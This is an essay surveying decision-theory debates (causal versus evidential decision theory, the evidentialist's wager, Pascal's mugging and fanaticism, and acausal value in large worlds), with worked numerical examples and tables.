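The oldest complaint against causal decision theory (CDT) is that its followers usually win less money in Newcomb's problem than evidentialists do. Causalists answer that they took the most money they could, given what was already in the boxes. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) adds that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and describes a sequence of choices in which evidentialists predictably do worse.

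Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* further challenges CDT with Betting on the Past, a case that needs no predictor. You must take one of two bets on whether the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | +$1 | −$10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 because you can't affect the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false. But if the past determines what you do, anyone who takes Bet 1 bets on a falsehood and loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, by a philosopher drawn to CDT, describes the conflict. Causalists want to take two boxes whenever that causally dominates. If they care only about speaking the truth, they also want to say "yes" when asked whether a deterministic theory they are confident in is true. Many existing decision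 theories don't permit both.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way to make money from people who follow causal decision theory (CDT). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. At least one box must contain money, so the probabilities you assign to each box containing money add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least a half. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, so you should buy it. But whichever box you buy will contain the $3 only a quarter of the time, so you lose 25 cents on average.

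In an extended version, the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents. You expect to buy a box the next day and lose 25 cents on average, so if you follow CDT, you pay. You have then lost 20 cents for certain, when you could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A causalist might avoid the loss by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that some agents can't do this, such as a computer program whose code the seller has read, and that the seller profits from even slight predictability. They also consider repairs to CDT, such as having the causalist consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the worst of them. This causalist would refuse the seller's boxes but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the argument counts more against standard CDT than against two-boxing.

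The classic objection to EDT is the smoking lesion. In this case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a medical condition causes both cancer and smoking. Susan would enjoy smoking, but smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. EDT therefore seems to imply that she should abstain, even though abstaining would not protect her. Evidentialists reply with the "tickle defence". The condition presumably works by making people want to smoke, and Susan can already feel whether she wants to. Once she has taken that desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits her to smoke.

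This defence may undermine EDT's case for cooperating with distant agents. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that in some forms of rational deliberation, introspection breaks the correlation in Newcomb's problem too, so EDT agrees with CDT. If introspection also told us everything our choices could reveal about distant agents, EDT would give us no reason to cooperate with them.

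Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a newer counterexample in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90 percent probability after tails and green with 90 percent probability after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

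John now sees red. If he doesn't pay, he should think torture is 90 percent likely. If he does pay, the lights over the two rounds must be either red then red, where the second is meaningless and the chance of torture is 90 percent, or green then red, which cancel out and leave the chance at 50 percent. His estimate if he pays is therefore between 50 and 90 percent. According to EDT, he should therefore pay, although paying has no effect on the coin.

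That looks plainly irrational, but the calculation relies on a disputed view of how to reason when you don't know which round you are in. The case also counts only against EDT. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose by considering what would follow if your decision procedure gave a different output wherever it runs. You would then take one box in Newcomb's problem, and John would keep his dollar. The wager also works under FDT, so rejecting EDT would not be enough to refute it.

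### The wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that altruists should generally follow EDT even if they think CDT much more likely to be right. Their argument has three premises:

1. Informed experts still disagree, so you should give EDT at least some credence.
2. Many other agents are correlated with you. This raises the stakes under EDT, which counts what your choice indicates about theirs. It makes no difference under CDT, because you don't cause their choices.
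3. When you are unsure which theory is right, you should hedge, giving more weight to the theory under which more is at stake.

The simplest way to hedge is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. You score each act by each theory, then average the scores in proportion to your credence in the theories. Let p be your credence in EDT and 1 − p your credence in CDT. If EDT favours one act by ΔE and CDT favours the other by ΔC, you should do what EDT recommends when

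p × ΔE > (1 − p) × ΔC.

In the paper's medical version of Newcomb's problem, Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor with 99 percent accuracy predicted that you would take only B, and none otherwise. Under EDT, taking only B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so ΔE is 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life whatever B contains, so ΔC is 1. With nobody else involved, you should take only B if your credence in EDT is above about 10 percent.

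Now suppose n other agents face the same choice, and your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to take one box too. Each adds 0.088 expected lives to the stakes under EDT, so ΔE becomes 8.8 × (1 + 0.01n), while ΔC is still 1.

| Correlated agents | ΔE (lives) | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 10 percent |
| 1,025 | 99 | 1 percent |
| 1 million | 88,000 | 1 in 88,000 |
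| 10 billion | 880 million | 1 in 880 million |

MacAskill and colleagues work out the second row and consider it conservative. They cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. If one in a million of those people faced similar choices and had this slight correlation with you, that would be ten billion people. So the wager works without a large world if humanity has a long enough future, but only if you are altruistic, because the lives that others save must matter to you.

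The general problem of tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs is hard to avoid in the bottom row. The paper introduces hedging as a rule for cases where the credences "aren't very different", but even credences of 1 and 99 percent are far apart.

### Is hedging rational?

Someone could act on whichever theory they find most credible, a policy philosophers call My Favourite Theory. MacAskill and colleagues give three arguments against it.

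One argument uses a case where Box A is visibly empty and Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take it alone. CDT is indifferent between taking only Box B and taking both boxes, while EDT favours taking only Box B by $980,000. Even someone who is 90 percent confident in CDT therefore has nothing to lose by taking only Box B. If Box A instead holds $980,000, EDT is indifferent, and someone 90 percent confident in EDT should take both boxes. Neither theory alone recommends both choices, because each is indifferent in one of the cases.

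They also appeal to intuitions about stakes. Suppose the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent one holds a stick of chewing gum. Taking both seems reckless, because under CDT you gain only the gum by doing so. Now suppose the transparent box also holds a million doses, and under EDT taking only the opaque box could gain you no more than a stick of gum. Leaving the transparent box behind then seems reckless. In an experiment they ran with others, people were more likely to take only the opaque box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

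Finally, imagine that a book from the year 10,000 conclusively proves which decision theory is correct, and reading it costs $5. Someone who followed only one theory would save the $5 and act on that theory immediately. With lives at stake, refusing to pay seems absurd.

The paper acknowledges that only the intuitions about stakes directly support hedging. The empty box example shows that a theory you doubt can break a tie, and the book example shows that finding the right theory can be worth paying for. You could accept both points and still refuse to let a theory you consider 1 percent likely overrule one you consider 99 percent likely. The chewing gum example does suggest that the less likely theory may prevail, but there almost nothing is at stake under the more likely theory, whereas in the medical case a human life is.

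Hedging is also a rule for choosing, so you could doubt it too. You would then need another rule for hedging between hedging and My Favourite Theory, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume it can be solved. They argue only that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

### Do the theories share a scale?

The inequality compares ΔE with ΔC, which makes sense only if the two theories measure value in the same units. Moral philosophers have struggled to make such comparisons between moral theories. If you are torn between a theory that requires maximising welfare and one that forbids killing, you have no way to tell how many lives saved would equal one broken prohibition.

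MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare because they differ only in which probabilities they use, not in how they value outcomes. A life saved is worth the same under evidential and causal decision theory, so both can use the same value function, and ΔE and ΔC are both numbers of lives.

A critic could reply that this choice of scale unfairly favors EDT. Suppose you put average and total utilitarianism on a common scale by making them agree about worlds with one inhabitant. In a world of a billion people, one more unit of welfare for everyone then counts a billion times as much under the total view, so the total view always wins. Perhaps EDT also wins because of how the scale was chosen.

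Measuring the stakes under CDT and EDT on a common scale doesn't favour EDT by definition, because the stakes can be lower under EDT. In one case, you can take a box with $10,000 for charity, a second box, or both. The second box holds $20,000 only if a 99 percent reliable predictor expected you to take it alone. Your evil twin, who always chooses as you do, faces the same problem with half the money and gives it to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. Under CDT the twin is irrelevant and the stakes are $10,000. Under EDT your choice is evidence of the twin's, which halves the stakes from $9,600 to $4,800.

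Even so, the authors expect such cases to be rare, and a critic may object that a scale on which EDT nearly always wins is little better than one on which it is guaranteed to win. But the alternative is to say that a life is worth less if EDT is true, which seems hard to justify.

### Evil twins in large numbers

A large population could contain many evil twins. It could also contain anti-correlated agents, who tend to take two boxes when you take one. Either would offset the good news from agents who share your values and choose as you do.

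MacAskill and colleagues reply that you should expect correlated agents to outnumber anti-correlated ones unless you have some reason to think you are special. An exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If anti-correlated agents were in the majority, you would still be following EDT by taking both boxes, and the stakes would again be very high.

The point about coincidence is weaker than it looks, because the stakes depend on how many good and evil twins you expect, and those expectations can balance even if the actual numbers don't. If you think a large majority of good twins is exactly as likely as an equally large majority of evil ones, the expected effects cancel, and ΔE falls back to the 8.8 lives from your own decision.

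So the wager needs some positive reason to expect more good twins than evil ones. You are one example of a mind that combines your way of reasoning with your values, and you know of no mind that combines it with the opposite values. Evolution may also push many species towards some of the same values, such as preferring happiness to suffering. These reasons are modest, but a small imbalance is enough. If a million agents each have a correlation of one percentage point with you, and you expect 50.1 percent to be good twins and 49.9 percent to be evil ones, you expect 2,000 more good twins than evil ones, nearly twice the 1,025 needed at a credence of 1 percent.

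### Infinitely many copies

If the universe is infinite and every physically possible arrangement of matter recurs in it, infinitely many exact copies of you face the same choice. Ordinary arithmetic can't express the wager in this case, even though having so many copies might seem to make it unbeatable. Infinitely many people save ten lives each if you all take one box and one life each if you all take both, so the total is the same infinity either way.

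MacAskill and colleagues therefore use a principle called Expected Catching Up, which considers larger and larger regions of space and time around the agent. One act is better than another if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. As the regions grow, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while those under CDT stay the same. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for hedging to favor the act EDT recommends, however large a difference in stakes the hedging rule requires. Finding a common scale for the two theories is also no longer a problem, because any finite exchange rate between them gives the same result in a large enough region.

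The principle has a serious defect. Suppose the people and their lives stay the same, but those whom anti-correlated agents save are moved closer to you than those whom correlated agents save. The principle now ranks taking both boxes higher, although the move has made nobody better or worse off. Anyone who denies that such moves matter must accept, given some other plausible assumptions, that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared. "The Evidentialist's Wager" concludes only that people who want to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the wager. Every altruist faces the problem of how to value infinite worlds, so it isn't a particular objection to this argument, but it leaves the infinite version much less secure than the one with 1,025 agents.

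### What the wager would license

If the wager succeeds, being confident in CDT doesn't justify ignoring acausal value. But the wager doesn't establish what EDT recommends. In the first row of the previous section's table on two value systems, helping is better by 5 million units according to EDT and worse by only 1 according to CDT, so a credence in EDT of about one in 5 million would justify helping. In the second row, where your influence on the other side is weaker, EDT also opposes helping, so the wager gives you no reason to help.

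The wager therefore supports research more strongly than it supports action. When the stakes under EDT are this large and could favor either choice, it is worth investigating which one they favor, much as it was worth buying the book. It doesn't follow that this research should displace work on preventing catastrophe. An altruist who works to prevent an AI takeover also gets evidence that similar agents are doing the same on their own planets, so a fair comparison has to count correlated agents for both kinds of work. The wager also doesn't show that anyone could make progress on the question in time for it to matter.

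Someone who rejects hedging can still use EDT to break ties. Suppose two research projects would reduce the risk of disaster on Earth equally well, and one would also clarify how to treat distant agents. CDT permits choosing that one. As in the case of the empty box, following EDT here doesn't mean overriding a credible theory with a doubtful one.

Even people who are certain of CDT have a causal reason to study how AI systems make decisions. The seller with two boxes needs a predictable customer, and a deterministic program is perfectly predictable to anyone who has its source code. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a decision theory that gives good advice to agents this predictable. An AI system that follows standard CDT could lose money to a seller who can predict its choices, even if it has no influence over agents in other galaxies.

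## Is this a case of Pascal's mugging?

In an extreme case of the evidentialist's wager, a credence of one in 880 million in EDT is enough to decide what an altruist should do. Many people who follow the argument that far feel they are being conned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gave this problem its usual name in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if you refuse, they will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill more people than anyone could count. You don't believe the threat, but it involves so many victims that even a tiny chance of it being true seems to make paying the better bet.

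*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with easier numbers. An unarmed mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers, and will use them to keep any promise, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The expected gain is therefore 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 happy days, compared with the one day the money is worth. Pascal always maximises expected happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

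Pascal argued that even a chance of infinite reward in heaven made it rational to believe in God. Yudkowsky finds that wager easy to answer, because there are just as many possible gods who reward disbelief, and the infinite rewards on both sides cancel. Huge finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, the difference in probability, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, outweighs everything else.

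You could try to lower the probability as the promise grows. One formal version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for every additional bit needed to describe it. A story that takes more than 332 bits to describe then has a probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, low enough to offset a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But the mugger could promise to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives. That number takes only a few symbols to write, and no story is complicated enough to offset it. Ever stranger hypotheses with ever larger payoffs will govern the decisions of someone who reasons this way, and the sum for their expected utility will never settle on a value.

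### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the problem arises without a mugger, and even without the rule that one should maximise expected value. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with 99.9 percent probability. You accept this swap and every later one, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

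Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. A theory that endorses every trade is reckless. It implies that a gamble with any chance of success, however tiny, is better than any sure good, however great, if the payoff is large enough. A theory that rejects some trade is timid. It implies that at some point no increase in the payoff makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other possibility is that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

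Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any likely, ordinary good.

### What the ways out cost

If you maximise expected value, you are reckless if and only if you put no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. The simplest way to avoid recklessness is therefore to set a limit. Near that limit, ten times as many happy years add almost no value, so you can refuse the devil's offer.

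Beckstead and Thomas argue that this has unacceptable results. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change the prize so that winning usually saves 10,000 people, but one time in a hundred it saves only 999. That looks like a clear improvement, and so does a further change to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 such changes, winning usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, but one time in a hundred it saves nobody. If your limit is low enough, the final raffle is no better for you than the original, so you must reject at least one of the changes.

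A limit also makes what we should do depend on what happens in places we can't affect. If a great many good things have happened in remote galaxies, the world may already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then have trivial value. This is especially awkward for anyone who believes the world is large, since a large world probably contains far more good than any limit low enough to stop the mugger would allow. Acausal value would then count for almost nothing, but so would preventing human extinction. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because further years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

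Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714. But almost any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a minute probability, so if you ignore all of them, you ignore even a 50 percent chance of ten happy years. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the extreme best and worst parts of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This handles the ten happy years correctly, but it is still timid.

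The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people it says you could affect, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of X others. The chance that you are one of them should therefore be roughly 1/X. The number of lives then cancels out of the expected value, and the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

Yudkowsky explored the drawbacks of this "leverage penalty" in a 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*. After you refuse to pay, the mugger tears open the sky and displays a console with a button that would save the promised lives. You would still have to refuse, because the penalty makes the claim so improbable that your neurons are more likely to have rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination of the scene. For the same reason, you would have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted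 all the evidence if it implied that we could have enough descendants.

The penalty is easier to overcome when the numbers are smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that our descendants could live 10⁸⁰ centuries in total, and that their fate depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes deliver about a million bits per second.

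According to the forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post concedes that such confidence would not rule out every long-shot gamble. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) instead treats the paradox as a reason to set decision theory aside when values are huge, since people managed without it for most of history. This is a reasonable response to the mugger, but without an independent test of when decision theory fails, anyone could use it to dismiss any argument that involves a large number and has an unwelcome conclusion.

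### The case for paying

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the conclusion that others try to avoid. In the paper's main example, you have $2,000 to give away. One charity is certain to save one person from malaria with it. The other does speculative physics, with a tiny chance that your donation will allow infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson thinks funding the physics is better, even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

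Wilkinson replies to those who find this absurd by arguing that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good reasons to distrust our reaction to the physics charity, but they are also reasons to distrust the intuition that each of the devil's trades is an improvement. Wilkinson concedes that some readers may prefer giving up that intuition to accepting fanaticism.

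Wilkinson's stronger arguments are about what rejecting fanaticism commits us to. Anyone who rejects it must sometimes choose between two options based on remote events that neither option affects, including events in ancient Egypt. They must also either rank structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. Often they must decline to rank two gambles even though they know how they would rank them if they learned more.

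The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once. A long shot that would have good results on average over millions of lifetimes will almost certainly fail in yours. Wilkinson grants that this matters when only your own life is at stake. In moral decisions, though, how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. Your decision theory matters here, because evidentialists regard their own choice as evidence about those other people's choices.

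### Where the small probability comes in

The case for acausal value involves enormous numbers, but Pascal's mugging also requires a tiny probability. Critics who call it a mugging could mean that we should have very little credence in acausal influence, that our influence on each distant agent is very small, or that a single research project is very unlikely to change anything.

Proponents of ECL partly accept the charge about credence, which they think is fair against someone who is almost certain of CDT and takes ECL seriously only because the stakes would be so high if CDT were wrong. Beckstead and Thomas find a related problem in the rule MacAskill and colleagues use for hedging. If you handle doubts about theories of value by maximising expected value across them, any credence in a reckless theory makes you reckless too.

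But few people have grounds for such certainty. Someone who gives EDT and similar theories a one in five chance of being right, about the share of decision theorists who favour one-boxing, and gives a large world even odds has 10 percent credence in the two main assumptions behind ECL. ECL also needs other assumptions, such as that distant agents care about what happens here and that we can tell what would help them. Three such assumptions, each with even odds, would reduce the figure to about 1 percent. You could reasonably decline a gamble with a 1 percent chance of success, but it is far more likely to succeed than one with a chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

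Dai's argument about richer universes is more open to the charge of Pascal's mugging because it has more steps. It would also let a small universe determine what happens in vastly larger ones, which is the kind of special position that Hanson's penalty makes improbable. ECL doesn't require us to be special in this way, because each correlated agent has much the same influence on the others as we do.

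### A million weak influences

Suppose your influence on each distant agent is tiny. This could mean that you make every agent very slightly more likely to help, in which case the effects add up, as in the examples of ECL above. It could also mean that you have a small chance of making a difference to each agent and usually make none. Oesterheld compares this second case to a box of a million balls. If each ball independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being blue, you can be confident that the box contains many blue ones.

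If you have an independent one in 1,000 chance of influencing each of a million agents, you should expect to influence about 1,000 of them. The actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The chance of influencing nobody is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is less than one in 10⁴³⁴.

These numbers depend on independence. The table compares three cases in which the chance of influencing any given agent is always one in 1,000:

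| How the chances are related | Chance of influencing nobody | Number influenced otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 percent chance that influence is possible; if so, an independent 1 in 100 chance for each agent | 90 percent | About 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Perfectly correlated | 99.9 percent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The three cases have the same average outcome, but the objection applies in full to the last one. There, the whole outcome depends on a single draw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Replacing the million agents with a trillion makes the payoff a million times larger without changing the chance of getting it, just as when the mugger raises the offer. When the chances are independent, by contrast, adding agents makes it more likely that you influence at least one.

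Doubt about the theory is the main reason the chances might not be independent. If CDT is right, your correlation with any of the million agents is irrelevant to what you should do, so the worry about weak influence becomes the worry about credence again. The middle row is probably the most realistic of the three, which suggests asking how likely the shared assumptions are to be true rather than how small the chance is for any one agent.

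### Does averaging remove the risk?

A single research project may well change nothing, even if acausal influence is real. But Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that in practice EDT requires altruists to be risk-neutral, choosing the option with the highest expected value however uncertain its outcome. This gives evidentialists a reason to mind the risk of changing nothing less than other people do.

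Suppose you can save one person for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but a cautious person could sensibly prefer the certain rescue. According to EDT, however, your choice is evidence about what many similar agents do when they face similar choices. If 10,000 of them choose as you do and the gambles are independent, gambling almost certainly saves between 14,500 and 15,500 people, while playing safe saves 10,000. Even a cautious person should then want everyone to gamble.

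With a finite number of agents, some people could be cautious enough to prefer the safe option. With infinitely many, gambling is certain to lead to a better world, at least if we compare infinite worlds by looking at larger and larger regions, so even the most cautious person should prefer to gamble. Wilkinson thinks you needn't be sure that there are infinitely many agents, because refusing to gamble would mean preferring a finite gain to a substantial chance of an infinite one. The argument doesn't work for one person who makes many choices over a lifetime, and Wilkinson had defended risk aversion against arguments of that kind in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2021). Anyone who finds risk neutrality absurd can take the new result as an argument against EDT.

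A one in a million chance of success is therefore less discouraging for an evidentialist than it sounds. If a billion civilisations fund similar projects because they reason as we do, and the outcomes are independent, about 1,000 of the projects succeed.

However, averaging removes only luck that is independent between agents. Wilkinson's proof allows outcomes to be correlated, as long as the correlation falls towards zero as the agents get further apart. Wilkinson finds this very plausible, since we should be able to infer less and less from our own outcomes about those of agents further away.

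Some causes don't weaken with distance. For example, how hard it is to align advanced AI may depend on facts about learning and computation that are the same in every galaxy. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is feasible, in which case each civilisation's effort has a 50 percent chance of success, and an 80 percent chance that every effort fails. Any one effort then has a 10 percent chance of success. But among a million civilisations, there is a 20 percent chance of about 500,000 successes and an 80 percent chance of none. More civilisations would not improve those odds, so a cautious evidentialist still has to consider the risk that every effort fails.

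Whether EDT is correct doesn't vary between galaxies either, so an evidentialist can't remove doubts about EDT by averaging across galaxies. Averaging also doesn't help the mugger's victims, because if nobody anywhere has magic powers, every victim who hands over his wallet gets nothing in return.

### Is research a way of paying the mugger?

Dai answered that finding out the right thing to do is not the same as paying the mugger, but had some doubt about whether this settles the matter. A solution to Pascal's mugging might also explain why we shouldn't try to escape from a simulation into a richer universe, though Dai thought the analogy too loose to make this likely.

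The answer works well for what Dai recommends. Greater philosophical competence would be useful even if ours were the only universe, so working on it doesn't need an astronomical payoff to be justified. The answer works less well for research that would be worthless unless acausal value turned out to be real, because such research takes money and people away from other work. Suppose the mugger asks Pascal to fund an inquiry into whether the magic powers exist. If the promised reward is large enough, the same calculation that led Pascal to hand over his wallet would lead him to fund the inquiry, and then a second one if the first found nothing.

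Whether funding this research is a case of Pascal's mugging depends on how the funder justifies the cost. Suppose a year of research has a 1 percent chance of settling whether AI systems should practise ECL, and developers have a 10 percent chance of acting on the result. The overall chance of success is then 1 in 1,000, so success must be worth at least 1,000 times what the money would otherwise achieve. This is a demanding standard, but a decision about how powerful AI systems treat other agents could conceivably meet it. If the chance were one in 10 quadrillion and the grant proposal relied on 10¹⁸ distant beneficiaries, the funder would be accepting the same deal Pascal was offered, with the same numbers.

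A funder who is worried about this can cap the payoff at, say, a million times what the money would achieve elsewhere, and check whether the project is still worth its cost. The first of these projects passes this test and the second fails. Dai's answer therefore applies to research with a reasonable chance of learning something useful, but not to an open-ended budget justified only by the size of the stakes.

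### The same charge against preventing catastrophe

Work on preventing catastrophe also combines enormous stakes with a small chance of making a difference. If Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percent saves 100 million lives in expectation. According to a forum *Summary* of Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count the charge of fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The mugging relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it, with no appeal to magic.

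Yudkowsky regrets that people now call almost any high-stakes appeal a Pascal's mugging, because high stakes don't make a probability low. Most researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe aren't tiny, and neither is the chance that a serious collective effort would reduce it. Only each person's share of the reduction is small. Suppose 10,000 people together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, an average of one in a million each. If they all ignored chances that small, nobody would do the work, and the risk would be one percentage point higher, a difference none of them considers negligible.

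Researchers who study acausal value can defend themselves in the same way if their field as a whole has a reasonable chance of finding something that matters. This defence doesn't help either group against a doubt that applies to all its members at once. Even 10,000 safety researchers will all fail if alignment is impossible, and so will everyone who works on evidential cooperation in large worlds if correlations give us no reason to act. Safety researchers can at least reduce their shared doubt by testing their methods, whereas nobody can test evidential decision theory.

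Yudkowsky's defence is also limited to effects no larger than the known universe. At that scale, he expects people alive at such an early and influential time to find ways of doing a great deal of good that have a reasonable chance of working. Preventing extinction falls within that limit, but most acausal value would lie beyond it, so anyone using this defence for acausal research must argue separately that the research has more than a tiny chance of mattering.

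## How much more value could lie beyond our causal reach?

In a large world, nearly everything good or bad happens where we can have no causal effect. But the value there can be many orders of magnitude larger than the part our choices influence, and that part can be much larger than what extra research could secure. So most of the value we could attain isn't necessarily beyond our causal reach.

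Suppose a trillion civilisations each have 100 units of value at stake, and ours can fund one of two research projects. A safety project has a 1 percent chance of preventing an AI takeover that would destroy 50 of our units. An acausal project has a 1 percent chance of improving how our AI systems treat distant values, a change worth 10 units. Funding either project makes a million other civilisations one percentage point more likely to fund the same kind of project, which adds an expected 10,000 projects elsewhere.

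| | Safety project | Acausal project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of our own project | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected value of 10,000 similar projects | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the total that comes from other civilisations | 99.99 percent | 99.99 percent |

This world has 100 trillion units at stake, and funding the safety project influences about one part in 20 billion of them. Almost all of that influence is beyond our causal reach, but so is almost all of the acausal project's. The safety project is five times as valuable whether we count one civilisation or all of them. With some other numbers the acausal project would be more valuable, but the size of the world doesn't affect which we should fund, because it multiplies the value of both equally.

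### Is a richer universe worth a hundred times as much?

Dai's argument about richer universes would break this symmetry if it worked. A universe with far more computing power than ours might hold far more value than all civilisations like ours combined, and most safety projects have no obvious effect on it. Dai and Christiano disagreed in 2018 about how much more such a universe would be worth.

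Both use a moral parliament to answer the question. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Newberry and Ord suggest giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so that a majority can't ignore everyone else. The usual alternative is to average the theories' scores, as the evidentialist's wager does, but averaging requires a common scale.

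Our universe can support something like 10¹²⁰ computing operations in total. Dai asked how delegates would react to learning that the true figure was 10 to the power of 10¹²⁰. Among those who care about astronomical waste at all, Dai thought more than 80 percent would consider the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. Christiano put the share at 50 or 60 percent.

Dai and Christiano disagreed more about what to do with such numbers. Dai gave each way of valuing universes its own delegates, so a substantial coalition would favour richer universes whatever the others thought. Christiano answered that many delegates also care about our universe, and that the ratio between the two shrinks towards 1 as your uncertainty broadens.

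Part of their dispute was about theories that give every universe the same total amount of concern and divide it among the contents, so that size alone adds nothing. Dai argued that a poor universe can still be worth far less than a rich one on such a theory, because if you spread your concern evenly over space and time, more than 99 percent of it falls on regions where nothing valuable could ever happen. Christiano replied that other ways of spreading concern don't go by location and put less of it on empty space. Suppose you give equal credence to a method that puts 1 percent of your concern on the valuable parts of our universe and a method that puts all of it there. Our universe then has 50.5 percent of the value of a completely full one, so the full one is worth about twice as much.

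### Which universe do you hold fixed?

The same beliefs can produce very different ratios depending on how they are averaged. Christiano suspected that Dai's hundredfold ratio came from a version of the two-envelope problem. In that problem, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours holds x, the other seems equally likely to hold 2x or x/2, an average of 1.25x, so you should switch. By the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

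Suppose you are 90 percent confident in a moral view on which a richer universe is worth 100 times as much as ours, and 10 percent confident in a view on which they are equal. If you set the value of our universe at 1, the richer one has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1, or about 90. If you keep the same beliefs but set the value of the richer universe at 1, ours has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109, so the richer one is worth only about 9 times as much.

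| Your credences | Ratio if our universe is set at 1 | Ratio if the richer one is set at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent "100 times as valuable", 10 percent "equal" | 90 | 9.2 |
| 80 percent "100 times as valuable", 20 percent "equal" | 80 | 4.8 |
| 50 percent "100 times as valuable", 50 percent "equal" | 51 | 2.0 |
| 50 percent "100 times as valuable", 50 percent "a hundredth as valuable" | 50 | 0.02 |

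In the last row, each universe is worth 50 times as much as the other, depending on which one's value you hold fixed. The second row may explain why Dai couldn't see where Christiano's example ratio of 5 came from. If 80 percent of delegates favour a ratio of 100 and the rest see no difference, setting the richer universe's value at 1 gives a ratio of almost 5.

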